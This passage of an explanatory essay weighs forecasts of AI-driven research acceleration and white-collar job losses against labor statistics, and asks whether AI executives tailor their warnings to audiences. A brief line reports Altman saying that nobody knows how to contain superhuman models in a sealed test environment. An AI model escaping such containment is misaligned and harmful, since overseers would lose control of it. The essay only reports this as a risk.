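Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Kwa (2026), also of METR, made a more modest estimate, based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research may not have increased as much. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive in every standard economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions.

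The tenfold figure is alarming, as Cotra suggests, but it also shows how strong the bottlenecks are. If researchers work ten times as fast and the models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra speed is lost to waiting for experiments and looking for harder ideas. On the same assumptions, researchers would have to work another four times as fast to double the pace of software progress again. The present speed-up is also still within the skeptics' ceiling of two or three times.

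Cotra nevertheless thinks that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, although Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A one-year forecast goes well beyond the public evidence, but ruling it out would be hard to justify when the people who have seen the private evidence have not ruled it out.

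In his 2023 talk, Davidson proposed that companies stop and check their safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of software progress. If Cotra's arithmetic is right, Anthropic has reached roughly that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

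OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied a lot by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model.

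These are a company's figures about its own agents, on tasks that its staff chose to hand over. The figures understate the agents' improvement if the staff now hand over harder tasks than they did in March, and overstate it if the staff have simply learned which tasks the agents are good at.

Simple arithmetic shows why people are still central to the work and how quickly that could change. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and success at one doesn't affect the next, an agent with a 46% success rate on each task completes all five about 2% of the time. In March the figure would have been well under 0.1%, and at a 90% success rate it would be 59%. Steady improvement on short tasks can therefore make little visible difference to long projects at first, then raise their success rate rather suddenly. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry and people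 can correct them.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Much of AI research is easy to check, since a model's scores show whether a new training method improves it. Choosing what to try next is harder to grade, and if agents remain bad at it, the pace of research will still depend on people.

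### Two kinds of inertia

People's lives might still change slowly even if AI's doubling time is shrinking. But "society has inertia" can mean two different things, and only one of them keeps that change slow for long.

In the first model, society closes a fixed share of the gap between itself and the technology each year. A wider gap makes people change faster, because bigger opportunities attract more effort. In the second, society can change only by a fixed amount each year, however wide the gap gets. The table compares the two when AI doubles every 6 months. In the first model, society adjusts at a rate of a tenth of the gap a year, an adjustment time of 10 years. In the second, it adds a tenth of its starting level each year. AI and society both start at 1. The numbers are illustrations, since nobody has a unit for how much society has changed.

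| Years | Technology | Society, if it closes a share of the gap | Society, if it changes by a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 256 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 69 | 1.5 |

In the first model, inertia only delays the change. Technology that doubles every 6 months grows at a continuous rate *g* of about 1.39 a year, and society settles at a level

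1 + 10*g* ≈ 15

times below it. Technology takes about two years to grow fifteenfold, so society ends up about two years behind, changing just as fast as the technology. The delay also gets shorter as AI speeds up. With 3-month doublings it is a little over 14 months.

In the second model, life changes slowly for as long as the limit lasts, but the gap between the technology and its use never stops growing. After five years, the technology is nearly 700 times ahead. This fits Altman's "manageable" better from day to day, but the unused capability that worried Mowshowitz keeps growing.

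The two models are almost impossible to tell apart after one year. Both predict a calm year or two, so such a period can't show which kind of inertia society has.

The two-year delay also depends on how one measures the gap. The first model assumes that a technology a thousand times better makes society change roughly a thousand times as fast, which is too simple. If society instead responds to the number of doublings it is behind, the delay grows to the full 10 years. After five years, the technology has doubled ten times and society only about twice. Even so, society eventually changes as fast as the technology does.

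### Which kind the evidence favors

Sales of AI look much more like the first model. In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described one exponential for what models can do and another, somewhat behind it, for their spread through the economy. Anthropic's revenue had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If customers could change only by a fixed amount each year, the company would have added about the same revenue each year, but it added roughly ten times as much as the year before.

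The wider industry has grown more slowly, but still very fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course for eightfold growth in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, without either company needing to grow faster.

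Amodei's account of who buys first suggests a fairly short delay. A single programmer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and start-ups adopt such tools "many months" sooner than, say, a large company that sells food. The large company has to consult its lawyers, change its security permissions and make the tool available to everyone. A delay of that length fits the first model with an adjustment time of about one year, which puts society seven or eight months behind. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, so inertia seems weakest in the laboratories that build AI.

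However, revenue measures what people buy, and they can buy a great deal of AI without living very differently. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says daily life "just kept going" after computers passed the Turing test. If daily life had followed the third column of the table since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it would have changed about eighteenfold by now, and no sensible measure would show a change that large. Either the delay for daily life is much longer than two years, or there is a limit on how fast it can change.

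Patel suggested another explanation, that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that an AI should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. Yet employers still pay people over $50 trillion a year. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and doesn't come only from the models' limitations. The rejected research papers suggest that Patel is at least partly right. If so, some of what looks like society's inertia is the models' weakness at messy, open-ended work, and it will disappear when they improve. A forecast of slow change that rests on that weakness assumes that AI will improve slowly, which conflicts with the warnings of rapid takeoff.

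AI could also shorten the adjustment time by doing the work of adjusting. Amodei told Patel that an AI model can rewrite the old software that gets in its way, but somebody still has to ask it to. If this cut the adjustment time in the first model from 10 years to 2, the delay would fall from about two years to one.

Some institutions look more like the second model. A parliament sits for about the same number of days a year however good AI gets, and a court hears one case at a time. Kapoor and colleagues value institutions partly for the stability this provides in a turbulent period, though they also want serious reforms. But if companies adopt AI at the pace of the first model while their regulators change at the pace of the second, the institutions meant to manage the transition will be the slowest part of society to change.

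Fast AI progress and slowly changing lives are easy to reconcile for the first few years and harder to reconcile after that. Firms' spending on AI already lags only a little behind the technology. Daily life lags further behind, and the evidence doesn't yet show whether this is a long delay or a lasting limit. If it is a long delay, Altman's "impressive but manageable" could accurately describe the early years but be a bad guide to the later ones.

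Anthropic's revenue may help to settle fairly soon whether AI can improve quickly while lives change slowly. If it grew tenfold a year from about $10 billion in 2025, it would reach $10 trillion in 2028, about a third of the American economy. Amodei told Patel that this growth obviously can't go on forever, and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026. If spending slows across the whole industry while the models keep getting better at messy work, society can probably adopt AI only so fast, however capable the models are. A slowdown at Anthropic alone could just mean that it had lost customers to a competitor.

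## The white-collar job forecasts against the record

Fast progress in AI would probably first disturb ordinary life through jobs. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Those figures come from Axios' paraphrase. In his own words, Amodei described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. Reporters have since attached the word "bloodbath" to the forecast, but it comes from the Axios headline and isn't in any of the remarks Axios quotes from him.

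Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so strictly speaking no outcome can prove him wrong. But he meant people to act on the warning, so it's reasonable to check it. The earliest date in his forecast was May 2026, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast has failed. The slowest version runs to May 2030, which is more than three years away.

Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in January 2026, in his essay and on stage at Davos, again with a window of one to five years. That window would end in January 2031, but the original deadline of May 2030 is fairer, because otherwise a forecaster could keep postponing the deadline by repeating the forecast.

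### The percentages in people

The US labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is roughly 170 million people. That gives:

| Unemployment rate | People out of work | Increase from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (June 2026) | 7 million | |
| 10% | 17 million | 10 million |
| 20% | 34 million | 27 million |

The low end of the forecast is about as bad as the worst month after the 2008 financial crisis.

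The losses so far look much smaller. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a job-market research group, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. They count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with the 33.4 million there would be if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The shortfall of 1.5 million is about 15% of the increase in unemployed people that would bring the unemployment rate to 10%, and less than 6% of the increase that would bring it to 20%.

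Even this comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because not every missing job leaves someone unemployed. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, and some people who would otherwise have taken office jobs presumably took one of those. The researchers also caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

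By the same count, the two parts of Amodei's forecast don't fit together well. Suppose a third of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs are entry-level. Losing half of those would put 5.3 million people out of work and raise unemployment only to about 7%. Unemployment would reach 10% only if nearly a third of all white-collar jobs disappeared, and 20% only if about five in six did.

The count may be too narrow. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) listed the core white-collar sectors as finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. If the November study used the same boundaries, it left out white-collar workers in other sectors, such as hospital accountants and factory sales staff, and counting them would bring the two halves closer together. Otherwise, Amodei must expect losses well above the entry level, or further losses in shops and restaurants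 as unemployed office workers spend less.

### What Altman took back

Altman never gave a number. On his brother's podcast in June 2025, he said that "a lot of jobs will go away". He also said that people have always been good at finding new things to do, and that he didn't believe this would ever run out. He made his "delighted to be wrong" remark eleven months later, in an interview with Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

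According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now". He defended having raised the risk and added, "it still may." So he conceded only that his timing was wrong, and because he had never published a date, nobody can tell how far off he was.

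He also gave a reason to expect fewer losses in the long run. He had tried handing his Slack messages and email to AI, then went back to answering them himself because "we really do care about our interactions with people". He said this "really updated" him toward thinking that the future of jobs would be very different from what he had expected.

One executive's inbox is a small sample, and unlike most junior analysts, a chief executive can choose which tasks to keep. In August, Altman explained the same habit to Senra differently, saying that part of him thinks of it as work. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If people answer their own messages because they value the contact, much of that work will stay with people even when AI does it better. If they do it out of habit, only the habit keeps the work from going to AI.

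### What Amodei said about the other 10%

Amodei appeared to change his mind on May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic event on financial services, where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive.

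He named two ideas behind this. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If AI does a share *p* of a job in no time at all, a worker who spends the whole day on the remainder can produce

1/(1 − *p*)

times as much as before, which is 10 when *p* is 90%. The other idea is the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal, not less, as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper steam power found so many new uses that they outweighed the savings.

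Whether the workers keep their jobs therefore depends on whether customers want ten times as much of what they make. Suppose the price falls in line with the labor needed, to a tenth of what it was. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to a lower price by the elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, employment changes by a factor of

10^(ε − 1)

With ε at 1, employment stays the same. At 1.5 it roughly triples, and at 0.5 it falls by about two-thirds. ε was evidently above 1 for Jevons' coal and may be for software. It is probably well below 1 for tax returns, since hardly anyone would file ten a year however cheap they became. Amodei's 90% remark is therefore true of some jobs and badly wrong about others, and he didn't say which.

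The argument also depends on people still having part of the job to do. At 99% automation, demand would have to grow a hundredfold to keep everyone employed, and at 100% no amount of demand would help. Given how soon Amodei expects AI to overtake people, the stage at which the last 10% of the job expands to keep them employed may be short.

He made a similar point at the event, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the economy more than usual could bring "weird behaviors and this big disruption". Buyers need time to find uses for cheaper services, and workers need time to retrain. He also said that companies can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

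A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei began with the gloomier part, "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI broadly replicates human thinking. In a footnote, he added that the pace of AI may overwhelm adjustments like the Jevons paradox, and referred readers to his January essay for the full argument.

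That footnote makes it hard to read the year as a retreat followed by a return. Amodei had published the argument against relying on Jevons four months before he invoked Jevons on stage. Rogelberg counts both chief executives as admitting they were wrong, and misreports Amodei's forecast as half of all white-collar jobs rather than half of the entry-level ones. But nothing that Rogelberg quotes from Amodei withdraws the forecast. He seems to have believed in January, May and June that the economy adjusts to new technology and that AI may be too fast for it, and to have changed which of these he stressed. (Some reporters connect the softer tone in May with both companies' plans to sell shares to the public.)

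Anthropic is more cautious about dates than its chief executive. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), also from June, says the company can't forecast AI's capabilities with confidence "even a few years from now". It bases its recommendations on what AI can do today or will do within about a year. That caution seems odd alongside a forecast that runs to 2030, although a warning needs less confidence than a plan.

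### What the unemployment figures can rule out

In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay on X called *Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?* Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that the essay draws on 18 months of the company's research. McCrory used official statistics to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. He found that unemployment had not risen more in the first group, which it should have if AI were putting people out of work.

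Comparing the two groups is better than looking only at the national rate, because a general slowdown raises unemployment in both, so its effect mostly cancels out. The national labor market was also healthy, with about as many job openings as unemployed people.

McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks listed for any occupation in the Labor Department's catalog. People who know their field well also get better results from Claude and recover more easily when it makes a mistake. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), McCrory estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But American labor productivity grew by 2.0% a year between early 2022 and early 2026, a small rise from 1.6% before the pandemic.

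McCrory doesn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in July 2027, "at least not because of AI". This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which leaves nearly three more years. If McCrory is right about the first year, unemployment would then have to rise by about two percentage points a year to reach 10% by May 2030. It rose faster than that after 2007, so this is possible, but it would take a shock like the financial crisis. McCrory also acknowledges that AI that automates innovation itself could change this outlook.

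His finding is limited because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A new graduate who has applied to banks but never worked in one doesn't count as an unemployed financial analyst. If employers cut back by hiring fewer beginners, the comparison could miss much of the resulting unemployment.

Studies like McCrory's are also less precise than they sound. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large an effect two earlier comparisons, one of them from Yale's Budget Lab, could have missed because of their margins of error. In surveys, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours as a result, or about 0.36 hours saved per hour of use. Meng and Chen's benchmark is the case where employers turn all of that saved time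 into job cuts. They re-estimated the Budget Lab comparison from national survey data and got an upper limit of 0.39, just above the benchmark. The data therefore can't rule out that every hour saved has eliminated an hour of employment.

This rests on several assumptions, mainly that the time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their job's exposure to it. The margin is also thin enough that a slightly more precise estimate could rule out the benchmark. But it usefully corrects headlines that report "no effect found" as "no effect".

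It also puts a rough ceiling on how many jobs AI could already have eliminated. About 163 million Americans have jobs. If employers had turned all of the 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours saved into job cuts, they would have cut between 2.3 million and 3.6 million jobs. That is more than the Burning Glass shortfall and far less than the 10 million at the low end of Amodei's forecast. To reach 10 million, AI would have to save about 6% of all working hours, roughly three to four times as much as now. At the pace AI is improving, this could happen well before 2030. The surveys may already understate the time saved, because workers can't easily report what AI agents do when nobody is using them.

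### The missing beginners

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed records from the payroll company ADP. The records covered the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

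They found no sign of widespread job losses. Overall employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

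0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, which does not mean that it fell by 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has been growing by about four percentage points a year. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by about 10%.

Employers did this mostly by hiring less. The rate at which young workers quit or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. Employment declines were largest where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

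They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and some of their own results count against it. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In a related comparison between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the shortfall for young workers is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who went to college. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be best at graduates' work, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

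National data show that a large relative gap in employment can exist without much absolute decline. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a shortfall of roughly 12% for young workers in exposed jobs relative to young workers in other jobs, after subtracting the same comparison for older workers. The number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed, while the number in other jobs had grown.

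Early national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Later work by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard covers a decline in Danish employment. Meng and Chen report that this decline isn't concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. If AI were taking over beginners' work, the losses should be largest where employers encourage its use most.

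There are possible answers to this objection. Danish employees may use AI whether or not their boss encourages it, and some employers may hold off hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year. But Meng and Chen also note that young workers in the same kinds of jobs fell behind in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. Employers who are worried about the economy tend to stop hiring beginners first.

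AI probably caused some of the 19% gap, but perhaps much less than all of it. The best evidence that AI played a role is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, when a gap caused by expensive borrowing should have started to close. Even if AI caused the entire gap, growth of four points a year would bring it to only about 35% by May 2030, so the decline would have to speed up for Amodei to be right about the loss of half of entry-level jobs.

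### Whether heavy job losses could feel normal

If unemployment reached 20%, the worst number in Amodei's forecast, 27 million more people would be out of work, but four out of five people in the labor force would still have jobs. The transition could therefore be gentle for a typical worker, who might call it "impressive but manageable", in the words of Altman's forecast.

The majority would still be affected, though, through people they know. Suppose someone has ten close friends and relatives in the labor force, each with the same independent chance of being unemployed. The chance that at least one of them is out of work is about 35% at 4.2% unemployment, 65% at 10%, and 89% at 20%. In reality, unemployment clusters in particular towns and professions, so the share of a person's friends and relatives who are out of work would range from none to nearly all.

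Amodei's scenario also differs from a recession, when most people feel poorer together. People who keep their jobs or own shares could be doing better than ever while a fifth of the labor force can't find work. Average income would still rise quickly, because an economy growing by 10% a year doubles in about seven years. Altman's prediction that society will get richer and try new policies could come true in such a country, but whether the people without jobs found the change manageable would depend almost entirely on those policies.

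Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, expects a milder disruption. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she describes a long "messy middle" between today's mostly intact job market and the abundance that AI companies promise. She expects most jobs to survive it, but the losses to fall on some of the best-paid and most coveted ones, which she thinks will be "politically explosive". People who expected to become lawyers can usually make themselves heard more easily than factory workers could, so a fairly small number of losses could make the whole period feel turbulent.

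How jobs are lost matters as much as how many are lost. A layoff happens on a particular date, and everyone in the office knows about it. When an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled, nobody in the office loses anything, and the person who would have taken the job never finds out it might have existed. This hurts young people who apply for months and may blame themselves, and the parents they live with.

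Reduced hiring could fulfill the first half of Amodei's forecast without any layoffs. Suppose that 30% of entry-level workers move on each year, through promotion or to another employer, and that companies replace only half of them. The number of entry-level jobs would then fall by 15% a year and halve in a little over four years. Employees would see little change from one year to the next except fewer new hires. The number of young workers in exposed jobs has actually fallen far more slowly, by about 3% a year since late 2022. At that rate, it would take roughly two decades to halve.

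Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment by 2030 would mean 10 million to 27 million more unemployed people in under four years. Some would be young people who can't get started, but an increase that large almost certainly requires employers to lay off established workers with mortgages and children. Most people might barely notice the loss of half the entry-level jobs, which Amodei also forecasts, but they would certainly notice 20% unemployment. Altman's claim that society will adapt in small steps is therefore compatible with a hiring freeze, but probably not with layoffs on this scale.

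Slow job losses could also become sudden. In its May 2025 account of how Amodei and others saw the danger, Axios described employers who stop creating new jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and then replace the workers they have, "almost overnight". The payroll records fit the early stages, but they fit an ordinary cautious job market equally well. The first clear sign of the last stage would be a rise in the rate at which people leave exposed jobs. That rate has been falling.

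Most of the proposed remedies suit layoffs better than unfilled vacancies. Amodei's June essay proposes wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. A 23-year-old looking for a first job has no previous wage to insure and no employer to keep them on. The tax incentives might even hurt beginners if companies keep existing staff instead of hiring. The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, has a proposal that would reach beginners. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that workers have several offers to choose from.

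## Whether the emphasis changes with the audience

In May 2026, Altman and Amodei both sounded calmer about jobs than they had a year earlier, and both their companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Rogelberg put the two facts in one headline and left readers to infer a connection. The charge of selective emphasis is that they stress whichever part of their view suits their listeners. If so, the reassurances and the warnings could all be sincere and still mislead, because many people hear only one or the other.

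### Versions of the charge

Rogelberg's version is about share prices. Each company had an estimated value of about $1 trillion, and mass unemployment would bring angry voters, new taxes and new rules, which investors dislike. A chief executive in that position has a motive to dwell on the encouraging half of the argument about jobs. (Rogelberg doesn't spell this out, but it's the natural reading of the headline.)

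Other critics think alarm helps sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that investors in the most valuable companies in history expect to own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. Anyone who believes AI could do that will easily believe it can answer their email. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not", and he doesn't say the danger is invented.

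But in his own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI, he found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI organizing book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, some of the companies would presumably have tried it in their advertisements. So the argument is more plausible for investors than for customers.

In February, Stout (2026) had already applied similar reasoning to jobs in *The billion-dollar justification*. He argued that a tool that makes people work 20% faster wouldn't justify the billions invested in AI, but one that replaces half of entry-level workers might. Stout, too, has an interest in the matter, since he runs webAI and argues for putting AI in the hands of individuals and organizations instead of concentrating it in distant systems.

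A third group of critics suspects the companies of wanting rules that only large firms can afford. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be setting the terms for their own safety rules. If a law made every AI developer spend $50 million a year on audits, a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to close. Anthropic takes in $50 million in under seven hours, based on the third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

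The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November fits this theory poorly, because it would slow the leaders most. A company whose models are a few months behind could use the leader's 60- to 90-day wait to catch up. Audits and licenses fit the theory better, depending on how small a developer has to be to be exempt.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from risks that already exist, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the companies may want to slow down because they are spending money so quickly. Anthropic's accounts don't support this very well. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9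 billion in the first half of the year. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it could run short of money later.

These theories conflict in places, since Rogelberg's headline makes sense if investors dislike hearing that AI will destroy jobs, and Stout's argument makes sense if they like it. Both could be true of different investors. A venture capitalist may want to hear about total transformation, while a pension fund worries about the politics. But a critic has to say in advance which investors a statement was for. Otherwise the critic can treat a calm remark as an attempt to soothe the market and an alarming one as an attempt to excite it, and nothing the speaker could say would count against the charge.

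### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has long taken the dangers of AI seriously. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he gives three arguments that the stories about hype, distraction and capture are "clearly false".

One is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, began doing the same that year. LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried, although he would have a commercial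 reason to sound worried if fear were good for business.

Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. People who quit over a danger are bound to be worried about it, so their departures don't show how common the worry is. The survey is better evidence of that, although worried researchers may have been more willing to fill it in.

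Alexander next argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superintelligence. The record of it is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would slide, and hoped that companies could be made to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 closely resembles this proposal, so he is unlikely to have invented it for a share sale. Altman also published his blog post calling superhuman AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity before he co-founded OpenAI.

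In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president asked for evidence that Anthropic's mission wasn't all marketing. Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic gave up far more than it needed to if it only wanted to seem careful.

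Alexander's last argument is that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb". The events of autumn 2026 mostly support him. After their warnings, the companies faced a federal investigation, a president who called the danger a hoax, and polls in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. But Anthropic then held the largest share sale on record, so the warnings can't have frightened investors much.

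The reply is strong against the claim that the warnings are insincere. It is weaker against the claim that large firms would gain from regulation, because people can honestly want a law that also helps them. It barely answers Serazio's argument, which is about the effect of the warnings and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Alexander doesn't defend the reassurances, and his evidence makes them harder to explain. If Altman has thought since 2015, and Amodei since 2013, that superhuman AI could kill everyone, their reassurances need more explaining than their warnings. Critics who call the warnings hype may be suspicious of the wrong statements.

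### Ten statements and their audiences

A speaker who tailors the message will sound different to different audiences in the same month, and much the same to one kind of audience from year to year. A speaker who has honestly changed their mind should sound different to every audience from then on.

The table lists ten statements in order of date, most of them already discussed. One of the new ones comes from an October 2026 episode of a business podcast, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Over a beer with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Altman explained why containing superhuman models in a sealed test environment is still an unsolved problem. Another comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.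 Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had tried to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" in it.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Main point | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | Readers of his blog | Living through superintelligence will probably feel manageable | Calm |
| May 5, 2026 | Amodei | Financial firms at an Anthropic event | People's remaining 10% of a job expands, though AI may move too fast | Mostly calm |
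| May 26, 2026 | Altman | A bank's conference | He is "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level jobs so far | Calm |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Readers of his essays | There is "a decent possibility" of lasting job losses | Worried |
| August 2026 | Altman | A business podcast | The economy's inertia makes the change smoother | Calm |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei | Readers of his essays | AI companies must slow down | Alarmed |
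| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Investors, in the S-1 | AI brings great benefits and serious risks | Muted |
| October 29, 2026 | Altman | A business podcast | Nobody knows how to contain superhuman models | Worried |
| November 30, 2026 | Altman | Readers of OpenAI's blog | AI must not get too far ahead of people | Alarmed |
| December 6, 2026 | Altman | A podcast with the investor Ben Horowitz | His confidence that full self-improvement would go well is "not super-high" | Worried |

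The last column is a matter of judgment, and someone else might call the June 2025 essay mixed.

### Altman's record

Altman's six statements fit a change of mind better than tailoring to his audience. Four were to business audiences, and he was calm in May and August but worried in October and December. The other two were for general readers, and he was calm in 2025 and alarmed in 2026. The date predicts his tone in all six, and knowing the audience doesn't help predict it.

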